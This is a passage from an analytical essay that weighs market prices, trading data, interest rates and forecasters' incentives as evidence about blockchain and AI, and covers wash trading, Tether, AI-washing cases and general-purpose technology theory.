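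Other researchers found similar reactions in larger or different samples. *I am a blockchain too* covers 713 announcements worldwide and reports an average gain of about 5% on the day, with higher gains for smaller firms, American firms and speculative announcements. *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* (Autore, Clarke and Jiang, 2019) reports an average initial gain of close to 13%, followed by reversals over the next three months. This pattern differed strikingly with the credibility of the investment, so investors could apparently tell real projects from vague ones, given time.

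A lasting share-price gain does not prove that a business is sound either. Feng, Li and colleagues contrast the short-lived blockchain gains with an older study of companies that added ".com" to their names during the internet boom, whose share prices rose and stayed up throughout the period studied. That study appeared in 2001, and by 2002 internet shares as a whole had collapsed.

The best-known case is Long Island Iced Tea, a small drinks company. In December 2017 it announced that it would rename itself Long Blockchain and shift its business to blockchain technology. Its share price rose 388% that day, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2021). The company had no blockchain product, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the registration of its shares in February 2021 because the blockchain business never began operating.

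In July 2021 the SEC (2021) charged three men with insider trading related to the name change. In *Iced Tea to Blockchain Pivot Prompts SEC Insider Trading Lawsuit*, Stempel (2021) reports that a man who controlled more than 30% of the shares allegedly told his broker about the change in advance. The broker allegedly told a stock promoter, who bought 35,000 shares. According to Willkie, the promoter sold them within hours of the announcement at a profit of $162,500. Whatever he believed about blockchain, he only had to guess correctly what other people would pay the next day.

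### Fake trades

An exchange can fake trading volume by selling tokens to itself, which is called wash trading. Volume may therefore be no better than price as a measure of use, even though it is meant to count what people do. Websites ranked exchanges by volume, and customers preferred the highly ranked ones, so an exchange that faked trades could earn more in fees.

Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, looked for signs of this in trades of four large tokens on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. They ran three kinds of test:

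- In many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The sizes of honest trades should show the same pattern.
- People like round numbers, so honest trades should cluster at sizes such as 100 or 500 units.
- In ordinary markets, very large trades become rarer with size at a predictable rate.

Exchanges licensed by New York State passed the tests. The better-known unlicensed exchanges failed more than 20% of them, and the obscure ones failed more than 60%.

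The share of fake trades can be estimated from trade sizes, because programs that fake trades tend to produce odd sizes like 0.4173 instead of round numbers. Suppose licensed exchanges have three unrounded trades for every round one, and an unlicensed exchange reports 100 round trades and 1,300 unrounded ones. About 300 of the unrounded trades are then plausible, and the other 1,000, or 71% of all its trades, are probably fake. By this method, wash trades averaged 77.5% of the volume reported by unlicensed exchanges. Faking 70% of its volume moved an exchange up the rankings by 46 places.

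The estimate assumes that honest customers of unlicensed exchanges round their trades as often as customers of licensed ones. If honest trading programs were more common on unlicensed exchanges, the method would count some of their trades as fake. *Crypto Wash Trading* checks for this. It also reports that Coinsquare, a Canadian exchange, admitted to about 840,000 wash trades in a 2020 settlement. The method does not work everywhere. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021), which examined individual accounts, found that trade sizes were of little use for detecting wash traders on exchanges that run as smart contracts.

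Even the genuine quarter of the volume mostly measures how often traders swapped tokens for dollars or for other tokens. Forecasters who cited trillions of dollars in volume as a sign of adoption therefore overstated how much trading there was and misunderstood what it was for.

### Did one buyer drive the 2017 boom?

Griffin and Shams studied Tether, the largest stablecoin, whose issuer shared a parent company with the exchange Bitfinex. They asked whether customers had "pulled" new tethers into existence by paying dollars for them, or the issuer had "pushed" them out without dollars behind them and used them to buy bitcoin.

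Blockchains record every transfer but not the owners' names, so Griffin and Shams used algorithms to group accounts that probably had the same owner. They then followed the tokens between exchanges from March 2017 to March 2018. After bitcoin fell, tethers flowed from Bitfinex to two other exchanges, bitcoin flowed back, and the price of bitcoin rose over the next three hours. The 95 hours with the largest flows, 1% of the period, accounted for 58.8% of bitcoin's compounded return. One large account was responsible for more than half of the exchange of tethers for bitcoin at Bitfinex.

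Prices often bounce back after a fall, which could produce part of this pattern without manipulation. To check, Griffin and Shams drew hours at random 10,000 times and looked at Tether flows to other exchanges, which they found had very little effect on prices. They also found that the purchases increased just below multiples of $500, as they would if someone were trying to keep the price above those levels. They conceded that the account might instead have belonged to a trader with extraordinary timing, and that their 58.8% could be too high or too low.

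Richard Lyons and Ganesh Viswanath-Natraj disagreed in VoxEU's *Stable coins don't inflate crypto markets*. They found that changes in Tether's total supply from August 2017 to November 2019 had no significant effect on bitcoin's price over the following 20 days. They argued that new tethers appeared when tethers traded above a dollar, as one would expect if customers wanted them. But they noted that data on total supply cannot test the claim about a single buyer. Both findings could be true, since one buyer's heavy purchases in a few well-chosen hours can move the price even if changes in Tether's supply don't move it on average.

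Tether and Griffin both had an interest in the dispute. Tether called the study flawed, partly on the grounds that it lacked accurate data on the timing of transactions. Griffin owns a firm that advises on financial fraud. Tether later admitted in a legal filing that cash backed only 74% of its tokens, according to Texas McCombs. The admission supports the suspicion about reserves but does not establish what happened in 2017.

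The evidence that one buyer had a large influence on the price is stronger than the evidence for his motives. His motives hardly mattered to anyone reading the price in 2017, because a single large account would have produced the same price chart as millions of new users.

### Shares and valuations of AI companies

AI companies can earn profits and pay them out, so their shares have a firmer basis for their value than bitcoin does, but most of the expected payouts lie far in the future. If payouts grow at a steady rate forever, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. With a required return of 10%, it is worth 20 times next year's payout if growth is 5% and 33 times if growth is 7%. Buyers who raise their guess about long-run growth from 5% to 7% will pay two thirds more for the same company, and nobody can measure that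 growth rate today.

Some of the money going into AI may also come from people who speculated on crypto. In the CFi.CN report, Barry Bannister, chief equity strategist at the broker Stifel, said speculative money had been moving from crypto into AI shares for two years. On December 3, while bitcoin fell, shares in the AI developer Anthropic rose more than 8% and those in the chipmaker AMD more than 6%. An encryption scare caused by AI's mathematical ability is some evidence of progress, so buyers may have had good reasons. But prices alone don't show which buyers had those reasons and which had found something newer to speculate on.

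Valuations of private companies are even weaker evidence. If an investor pays $5 billion for 1% of a company, the press reports a valuation of $500 billion, though the other 99% did not change hands. People who think the price is far too high have no practical way to bet against it. New investors also often have the right to get their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold for a low price, so their 1% is worth more than anyone else's.

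### Sales, and suppliers who finance their customers

Sales are firmer evidence, because customers have paid for something to use. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, doubled its revenue from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026). Data centres supplied about 93% of that revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion.

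Chips lose value as newer ones come out, so hardly anyone buys them hoping to resell at a profit. Buyers must expect to earn money by running them or renting them out. But Nvidia's sales are only indirect evidence of the benefit to users. A cloud company orders chips for the demand it expects over several years, and if it expects too much, Nvidia will still have recorded the sales. What AI companies earn from their own customers is more direct evidence.

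Some customers also buy with the supplier's money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns a stake it values at $10 billion, but it has in effect swapped the chips for shares. If the AI company fails, the shares become worthless, and the sales turn out to have depended on the chipmaker's own optimism.

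Nvidia has made investments of this kind. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia.

Nvidia's sales are much larger than these sums. Four quarters like the latest would bring in $463 billion. If OpenAI spent the whole $30 billion on Nvidia's chips within a year, that would be about 6.5% of the total. Suppliers can also help customers in less visible ways, such as guaranteeing their loans or promising to rent unused computers. But even if Nvidia's total support were three times the $30 billion, it would account for only about a fifth of a year's sales, too little to explain why sales doubled.

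Supplier financing also differs from wash trading, which produces nothing, because the financed chips exist and someone runs them. The financing exaggerates customers' ability to afford the chips more than it exaggerates the amount of computing being done.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

One AI price does track the technology closely. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. That 750-fold fall is much faster than the average, so the 13-fold figure is a better guide.

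This price is informative because Epoch measures it at a fixed level of ability. Customers pay to get a question answered, regardless of what the answer might sell for next year. When the price falls, developers have usually found a cheaper way to do the same thing, through better models, better chips or both.

AI companies might also sell below cost to win customers, which would exaggerate the fall in prices. But a company that went from charging twice its costs to charging half of them would cut its price fourfold only once, while the measured fall is 13-fold every year. A more serious problem is that developers can train models on material that resembles a well-known test, so that small, cheap models score well on it and do worse elsewhere. This may account for some of the measured fall. The fall also shows only how quickly existing abilities become affordable, and a science test doesn't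 measure how useful those abilities are in a job.

Faster mining machines don't make Bitcoin cheaper to run, because miners still spend nearly as much as the new coins are worth. A higher bitcoin price therefore makes the network more expensive to run. The price rises that enthusiasts celebrated in 2017 and 2021 increased the cost of processing payments.

### What interest rates imply

The last and most ambitious price to use as evidence is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, because it would summarise what the whole market expects from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post and later in an academic paper. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or, if it escaped human control, might kill everyone. People who expect to be rich or dead in 20 years have less reason to save now, and those who expect to be rich also have more reason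 to borrow. In both cases the supply of loans falls relative to demand, so real interest rates should rise.

"AGI and the EMH" (2023) argues that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when it was published, so it concludes that either investors thought transformative AI unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong.

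A simple version of the model shows how strong the effect could be. Assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich, and that people value the future 1% less for each year they have to wait. The interest rate *r* then follows from the growth in their consumption, *g*:

1 ÷ (1 + *r*) = 0.99 × the average of 1 ÷ (1 + *g*) over everything that might happen

| What people expect for the coming year | Real interest rate |
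|---|---|
| consumption grows 2% for certain | 3.0% |
| 90% chance of 2% growth, 10% chance of 30% growth | 5.3% |
| 85% chance of 2% growth, 10% chance of 30% growth, 5% chance of a 30% fall | 2.9% |

A one-in-ten chance of an AI boom adds more than two percentage points to interest rates, which is easy to detect. But a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster cancels that increase, because people save more to prepare for bad times. Low rates might therefore mean that investors expect nothing unusual, or that they see some chance of both a boom and a disaster.

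The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds evidence from inflation-linked bonds and surveys in many countries that higher growth expectations raise long-term real rates. These expectations were for growth of a few per cent a year, and the relationship could be different at 30%.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the same goods, or goods that do not exist yet. Someone who expects to own three cars in 2045 has little reason to save for a fourth, but someone who expects an expensive new treatment to add 20 years to her life has good reason to save for it. If enough people did the same, their saving would push interest rates down.

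Competition for a share of AI wealth could also change the prediction for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over human work and each household controls a share of the AI that depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the baseline cases, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, against about 3% without the competition, although a rush to save might be expected to lower them. If the model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that the market does not expect transformative AI soon. The result depends on an assumption about who ends up controlling the AI, which nobody can yet check.

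The extinction half of the argument is weaker than the growth half. Someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely still has an 80% chance of having to repay her debts. If she borrowed to spend everything now and extinction didn't happen, she would be ruined, so she may well go on saving as before.

Much of the dispute is about whether bond traders have thought about AI at all. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, another posting of the original argument, pointed out that a trader who expected AI soon could profit by borrowing at today's low rates. If the real rate on a 30-year bond rose from 2% to 5%, the bond would lose about 58% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain that amount. The trader would profit once other traders changed their minds, even if the AI had not yet arrived. But she might have to hold the position for years while it lost money, and few funds let their managers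 do that. So the market's failure to react is some evidence against fast growth from AI, but weaker evidence than a price that many informed people trade on every day.

Real rates were rising again in late 2026. According to the CFi.CN report, Joni Teves, a precious metals strategist at UBS, attributed the weak gold price in the last quarter partly to higher real rates and said markets expected a stricter Federal Reserve. A rise caused by a central bank fighting inflation is weak evidence about AI. The argument depends on rates for loans of 30 to 50 years, over which the central bank has less influence.

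Low rates are also compatible with what AI models can already do. In its December warning, the NSA cited their success with previously unsolved mathematical problems. Chow and colleagues' argument is about how fast people expect the economy to grow, and a bond trader can accept the whole warning and still expect growth of 2%.

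## Who made the forecasts and what they gained

Most of the people who forecast that blockchain would transform finance and trade did not risk losing money if they were wrong, unlike a bond trader who misjudges AI. Many of these forecasters earned more from a high forecast than from a low one, whether or not it came true.

### What each group sold

Consultancies made money by selling projects. PwC, which expected blockchain to add $1.76 trillion to world output by 2030, also advises companies on new technology, so a director who read its report and worried about falling behind was a potential client. PwC would keep that client's fees even if the forecast later proved wrong. Consultancies could also earn money from failed projects. ASX, the Australian exchange, hired Accenture first to review its blockchain project and later to help build the replacement.

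Analyst firms, which advise companies on what technology to buy, sold subscriptions, reports and conference places. Pollock and Williams, in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, describe an industry of several hundred firms, worth $6 billion and led by Gartner. On its web page *Blockchain Technology*, Gartner forecast that by 2023 blockchain would support the movement and tracking of $2 trillion of goods and services a year. On the same page it offered a free e-book to readers who filled in their contact details, advertised its conferences and invited questions about becoming a client. It also printed a testimonial from the chief information officer of the Australian exchange, ASX, who credited Gartner with helping ASX understand what blockchain would do for its business. ASX paused its blockchain project in November 2022, and TradeLens, the freight platform of Maersk and IBM,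 closed early in 2023, the year the forecast was for.

Software vendors such as IBM could use high forecasts to win customers and to persuade companies to join shared networks. They lost more than the forecasters did when the forecasts were wrong, because they had to build the software. Maersk and IBM, for example, spent about five years on TradeLens.

Token holders had the most direct interest in the forecasts. If a fund holds $20 million of a token and publishes a forecast that lifts the price by 5%, it gains $1 million that week and can sell years before anyone checks the forecast. But funds that believed their own wrong forecasts lost more than funds that didn't, because those that kept their bitcoin through 2022 lost about two thirds of its value.

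Conferences and newspapers made money by attracting audiences, and predictions of a revolution probably attracted more people than predictions of slightly cheaper bond settlement. The speakers often stood to gain too. Jamie Burke, who ran a firm that invested in blockchain start-ups, told the NEXT conference in 2016 that people could dismantle the big internet platforms and rebuild them with more widely shared ownership. The analyst firm Forrester attributed the hype among journalists and vendors equally to commercial self-interest and a genuine desire for innovation.

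### Why a wrong forecast cost so little

Suppose a consultancy can forecast that a technology will add either $3 trillion or $300 billion to output. The higher number would get into the newspapers and bring in an extra $2 million of contracts. If it proved wrong, the firm could lose $10 million of business, but only if somebody looked up the old forecast and clients cared. If the chance of that is 5%, a firm that is certain the higher number is wrong still expects to gain $2 million and lose $500,000 by publishing it. The lower number would be more profitable only if that chance exceeded 20%.

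That chance was small for blockchain. Journalists quoted the numbers and left out the methods, as CoinDesk did with the World Economic Forum's survey. The forecasts were also for dates years away. A client who bought a one-year Gartner subscription in 2019 could renew it about eleven times before anyone could check Gartner's forecast for 2030, and the analyst who wrote the forecast might have left by then.

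In *The business of expectations* (2010), Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh describe a Gartner analyst who read his old forecasts back to more than 200 people at an annual conference. In 1996 he had forecast that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years later, he asked the audience who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. A few more did when he asked who had courses that were partly online, and he said that part of the forecast was on its way.

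The analyst had also forecast that Western Governors University, a new online institution, would have a dramatic impact on higher education. When the audience laughed at the name, he replied that it had at least shaken up the other universities. Pollock and Williams called it largely a failure, but it has since become one of the largest universities in the United States, so the analyst may have been more right than he or his audience knew. Pollock and Williams found no sign that failed predictions of this kind hurt Gartner's reputation, and concluded that they mattered little to the company.

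Gartner took much more care over its Magic Quadrant, a chart that ranks competing suppliers. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that anything he published took 42 days and at least two reviews by colleagues, and that up to 17 people might review something controversial. Suppliers with low rankings also checked the text closely, and one claimed to have refuted every sentence of an analyst's comments. Suppliers have a reason to look for mistakes in a ranking because it affects this year's sales. No company loses enough from a forecast for 2030 to check it as closely.

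Clients act on what Gartner tells them about suppliers. Pollock and Williams watched an English council choose customer-management software. The council favoured a supplier that Gartner's analysts had never heard of, and Gartner advised against it. Another Gartner analyst later met the supplier, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the first advice, but the council still dropped the supplier.

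People in the industry disagree about whether vendors can buy favorable opinions from analysts. Horses for Sources, the blog of the analyst firm HFS Research, alleges that big analyst firms train their analysts to say nothing that could lose a paying vendor's account. HFS competes with those firms, so it has a reason to criticize them. Rocket Watcher's *Industry Analysts* argues that buyers would stop paying for the advice if they suspected that vendors could purchase it. This argument is convincing for rankings, which buyers use to choose a product, but less so for forecasts of a technology's total value, because a high forecast offends no vendor and buyers rarely find out that it was wrong.

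Readers can see mostly high forecasts even if all forecasters publish exactly what they believe. If ten economists estimate the value of a new technology, newspapers will tend to report the highest estimate. People who think blockchain is nearly useless also seldom join a consultancy's blockchain team.

### How NEXT dropped the subject

NEXT, a technology conference that also publishes articles, covered blockchain from 2016 to late 2022 and then stopped. In 2026 it admitted that it had published "no post-mortem". Its organisers had not concluded that blockchain had failed, and had not noticed that they were dropping the subject.

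NEXT published several warnings in those years but did not pursue them. In November 2017 it observed that the promises about tokens resembled those made during the internet boom twenty years earlier, and that people might repeat the same mistakes. In 2021 its coverage moved from protocols and identity systems to digital collectibles and status, and paid less attention to whether anyone was building the promised systems. In August 2022 it noted that an energy crisis might block blockchain's progress, and a few months later that investment stories had come to dominate the subject.

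NEXT would have gained little by admitting its errors earlier. Its audience was moving on to other subjects, and its speakers would not have welcomed a list of their mistakes. By 2026, though, admitting error was a good way to introduce an article about AI. The article is candid about tone and attention, but it does not review the old predictions individually or identify which had dates. The crypto writer 0xsmac was more thorough when he scored 46 of his own forecasts.

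NEXT sees the same pattern in AI announcements. Its example is Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres, which its backers announced at the White House as a $500 billion commitment. More than a year later, according to NEXT, the venture had hired no staff and broken no ground. The $500 billion figure therefore described the venture poorly, although OpenAI did get new data centres in that time, including one in Abilene, Texas, that it uses through Oracle.

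### How expectations attract money

A forecast can also change what it predicts. The sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* that expectations about an unknowable future give people a common focus and affect who receives money (summarised in Carrigan 2019, *The consequences of our expectations*). Pollock and Williams cite a similar finding by Geels and Smit that promoters deliberately set their first promises high to attract sponsors and win a new technology some protection while it is still weak.

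Moore's law is the standard example of a successful forecast. It predicted in the 1960s that microchips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate, and chipmakers believed it, so they paid for the research that made it come true. Pollock and Williams warn that a widely believed forecast can still fail, because other companies and events can always interfere.

UBS and other banks also invested in blockchain through the start-up R3, and ASX bought a stake in its blockchain supplier. Money could pay for software, but it could not make shipping lines trust Maersk or governments accept digital cargo documents. AI developers can turn money into better models more directly, by buying chips and training larger models for longer. High expectations attract investment, so they can help AI capability forecasts come true. They do less for impact forecasts, which also depend on how thousands of other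 firms reorganise their work.

### The same firms on AI

PwC and Gartner, which forecast blockchain's value in 2019 and 2020, have also forecast AI's value. Their first AI forecasts came before the blockchain ones.

| Forecast | Published | Due | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, blockchain: $1.76 trillion, or 1.4% of world output | 2020 | 2030 | addition to output |
| PwC, AI: up to $15.7 trillion, or 14% | 2017 | 2030 | addition to output |
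| PwC, AI: about 1%, 8% or 15% | 2025 | 2035 | addition to output, in three scenarios |
| Gartner, blockchain: more than $3.1 trillion | 2019 | 2030 | "business value", undefined |
| Gartner, AI: $3.9 trillion | 2018 | 2022 | better customer experience, new revenue and lower costs |
| Gartner, AI: more than $2 trillion | 2025 | 2026 | spending on AI products and services |

PwC used the same kind of economic model for blockchain and AI, so its AI figures also depend on assumptions about who will adopt the technology and how much they will gain.

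The AI forecast for 2030 is easier to check because it is so large. Ordinary revisions to the statistics would hide the 0.36% that blockchain was supposed to add in 2025, but not a gain of 14%. If most of that gain came in the four years to 2030, it would add more than three percentage points a year to world growth, roughly doubling the usual pace. PwC did hedge the forecast with "up to", and its later scenarios for 2035 range from 1% to 15%. That range honestly reflects PwC's uncertainty, but without a probability for each scenario, almost any result would be consistent with it.

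Gartner's forecast of $3.9 trillion in value from AI in 2022 would have been nearly 4% of that year's world output. Only 13.3% of German companies used AI in 2023, so the forecast was probably far too high, but nobody can prove it because nobody adds up the value of better customer experience. Gartner's forecast of AI spending is much better because clients can check it against suppliers' reported sales within about a year, when many of those who read it are still clients. But it also counts phones and computers with AI chips, which many people would have bought anyway, and spending does not measure whether the buyers benefit.

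Some AI forecasts are harder to check than any of these. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises of AI that could do any intellectual task a person can are too distant and too vaguely defined to test, which keeps investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would. This is a fair criticism of forecasts with no date or test, but it does not apply to a forecast that a model will reach a stated score on a stated test next year. The paper also gives no date for its own premise that such AI is not technically feasible.

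Researchers have financial motives as well. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) points out that many leading academics receive money from technology companies, and that funders who expect quick results reward scientists for exaggerating how new their work is. In one case, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and used the result in its marketing. Others eventually caught the cheating, which is easier when a claim concerns a shared test.

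### False claims of using AI

An iced tea company's share price soared in 2017 when it announced it would put "blockchain" in its name. Some companies have since claimed to use AI when they did not, which regulators call AI washing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought its first such cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions (Fortune, 2024). Delphia had said it used AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big". It paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

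The sums come from Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a review by a law firm that defends companies in such cases and so has some interest in making them sound alarming. It also describes two larger cases:

- Kubient sold software that it said used AI to detect fake views of advertisements. It told investors in its first share offering that the software had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, although it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.
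- Nate raised more than $40 million for a shopping app that supposedly completed purchases without human help. Prosecutors allege that its automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. The founder, Albert Saniger, has pleaded not guilty. His is the first of these cases to head for trial.

GenesisAI, a start-up with a marketplace for AI models, told investors that its revenue could reach $250 million by 2024. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, but its marketplace was never commercially viable and its revenue projections had no reasonable basis. The founder did not admit the allegations but agreed to pay about $109,000 in penalties, repayment and interest, around 2% of the money raised.

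The SEC mainly polices what companies tell investors, and it charged GenesisAI because the company was selling shares. Gartner faced no such charge because it was selling advice, although within five months it published two forecasts of blockchain's value in 2025 that differed almost ninefold. A consultancy's research report can influence far more money than GenesisAI raised. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing AI companies' disclosures, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

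AI washing shows that investors will pay for the label, as they did with blockchain. It is poor evidence about whether the technology works, because fraudsters also imitate technologies that do. Quinn Emanuel describes how Nikola, a maker of electric trucks, filmed a prototype rolling down a slope as if it were moving under its own power. Other companies were building electric vehicles that worked.

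### Legal liability and outside checks

When a company first sells shares to the American public, buyers can sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law that protects listed companies' forecasts when they carry proper warnings does not cover a first offering. Blockchain's forecasters mostly made their predictions in reports, speeches and press releases, where they ran much less legal risk.

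Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for such an offering in October 2026. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in its first amended filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a second amendment, on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

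Legal liability makes it riskier for Anthropic to invent a claim like this. But the claim is partly a forecast, and a court would mostly ask whether Anthropic believed it and had reasonable grounds, which could be true even if the forecast was too optimistic.

Outside evaluators can check some of the grounds. On November 5 METR, a research group that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on the main point. That is still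 better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR saw the evidence and could disagree with the company.

METR did disagree. It said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

### Reasons to forecast low

A developer can also gain from understating its forecasts. If it sells shares, it wants investors to expect growth, but it may not want regulators or customers to think about danger, and rapid progress can suggest both. Anthropic gives 90 pages of its filing to risk, including "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Lawyers advise companies to list every risk, because investors can hardly complain later about one they were warned about, so the number of pages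 is a poor guide to what Anthropic believes.

Warnings about a technology's dangers can also advertise it, because they imply that it is powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of saving humanity lets investors present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty.

Critics and rivals have an interest in low forecasts. An analyst firm can sell caution, as Forrester did for blockchain in 2018, and a company whose business AI threatens wants its investors to believe the threat is small. Low judgements can also be wrong. Thais wrote in 2024 that the limitations of large language models left them "perhaps of limited practical utility", but by the spring of 2026, 45% of employed Americans were using generative AI for their jobs.

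A forecast can be true even if the forecaster had a motive to make a false one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology will have a large effect. A consultancy that sells projects would predict a large effect 95% of the time if one were coming and 90% of the time if not, so its forecast should raise the reader's estimate only to 31%. The same forecast from a disinterested expert, who would make it 80% of the time if a large effect were coming and 20% of the time if not, should raise the estimate to 63%. The consultancy's forecast is very weak evidence, but it gives the reader no reason to go below 30%.

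Forecasts that go against the forecaster's interest are stronger evidence. Marvin Erdly of IBM was believable when he admitted that TradeLens was not a product without the other shipping lines, partly because the admission could only hurt sales. Statements that serve the speaker's interest can still be right. Inna Kuznetsova's doubts about TradeLens's appeal to shipping companies were justified, even though her booking service, INTTRA, stood to lose business if TradeLens succeeded.

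## Telling a general-purpose technology from a bubble

A consultancy that sells projects would have forecast a transformation whether or not one was coming, so judging a new technology early requires a test of the technology itself. Economists have built one around the idea of a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1995 for the few inventions, such as steam power and electricity, that keep raising output in many industries for decades. Other researchers study bubbles, in which investors pay far more for a new technology than it will ever earn. AI could be a general-purpose technology, a bubble, both or neither, though people often ask which of the two it is.

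### Electricity and the three criteria

*Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) gives three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Many industries use it, it can keep improving, and it enables the industries that use it to invent things of their own. Electricity first lit streets and ran trams, then spread to factories, offices and homes. Engineers kept making it cheaper to generate, and other manufacturers invented refrigerators and washing machines that depended on it. Paint meets the first two criteria, since nearly everyone uses it and chemists keep improving it, but a better paint rarely leads its buyers to invent anything.

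Makers and users of a general-purpose technology spur each other to improve and invest. When factories bought electric motors, motor makers had the money and a reason to develop smaller ones. Factories could then put a motor on each machine and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This increased their demand for electricity, so power companies built larger stations, electricity became cheaper, and more factories bought motors. By contrast, an ordinary invention raises output once, and further investment in it brings less and less.

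This loop hardly started for business blockchains. Shipping lines that did not want to join TradeLens, Maersk and IBM's freight platform, were not going to invent new services for it.

The loop can take a long time to start even for a good technology, because inventors do not know what other people would build. Bresnahan's model of the problem comes down to this:

expected gain = value of the invention alone − cost of developing it + *s* × *k* × extra value of combining it with someone else's invention

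Here *s* is the share of the extra value that the inventor can keep, and *k* is the inventor's estimate of the chance that a matching invention exists. Suppose a small motor costs 10 to develop and would earn 8 by itself. Combining it with a redesigned lathe would create a further 12, of which the motor maker would keep half. The expected gain is 8 − 10 + 6*k*, so the motor is worth developing only if *k* is above one third. A motor maker who has never worked in a lathe factory might put *k* at one in ten and give up. Once somebody has shown an electric lathe at a trade fair, *k* rises above one third and the same motor becomes worth developing.

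The model may also explain why specialists in a technology can be poor judges of its uses. The blockchain specialists PwC interviewed knew how shared ledgers worked, but forecasting the value of ledgers in the coffee trade mostly requires knowing what importers would do with them.

### Why the gains come late

London and New York had generating stations by 1881, but a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Steam-powered factories were tall buildings in which a single engine drove every machine through belts. The newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David's 1990 explanation that factory owners had no reason to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked, so electric lighting and motors did not reach half of their potential market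 until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright) describes the surge in American productivity during that decade as the eventual benefit of electrification. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the era of electrification from 1894 to 1930.

Measured productivity can fall at first when firms adopt a general-purpose technology. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a week, and the firm buys new software and assigns ten of them to redesign the work around it. Output drops to 90 units, and statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, although the redesign is valuable. Two years later the ten return to their old jobs and the firm produces 115 units a week. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) describes this pattern, known as the productivity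 J-curve, in data on firms' spending on information technology.

The rise after the fall is not guaranteed. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a study of American hospitals that introduced electronic medical records. Those in places with few health IT workers still had much higher costs and little benefit six years later.

The theory therefore predicts poor productivity figures in a general-purpose technology's early years, but a technology that will never be useful also produces poor figures. Telling the two apart early requires evidence other than productivity.

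### Testing 21 technologies with job advertisements

Most earlier attempts to identify general-purpose technologies counted patent citations, which take about ten years to become informative. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology*, used job advertisements instead, because firms have to hire people before they can build anything. They had 202,049,236 American postings from January 2010 to October 2019, which the company Burning Glass collected from more than 40,000 online job boards.

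The study used all 21 technologies from Gartner's "hype cycle" lists of 1995 to 2019 that could be matched to a skill in the postings. These lists name emerging technologies that people are excited about. Every technology in the study had therefore attracted hype, including "Web 2.0", which few people now mention, so hype could not separate the important ones from the rest.

The researchers turned Bresnahan's criteria into four measures:

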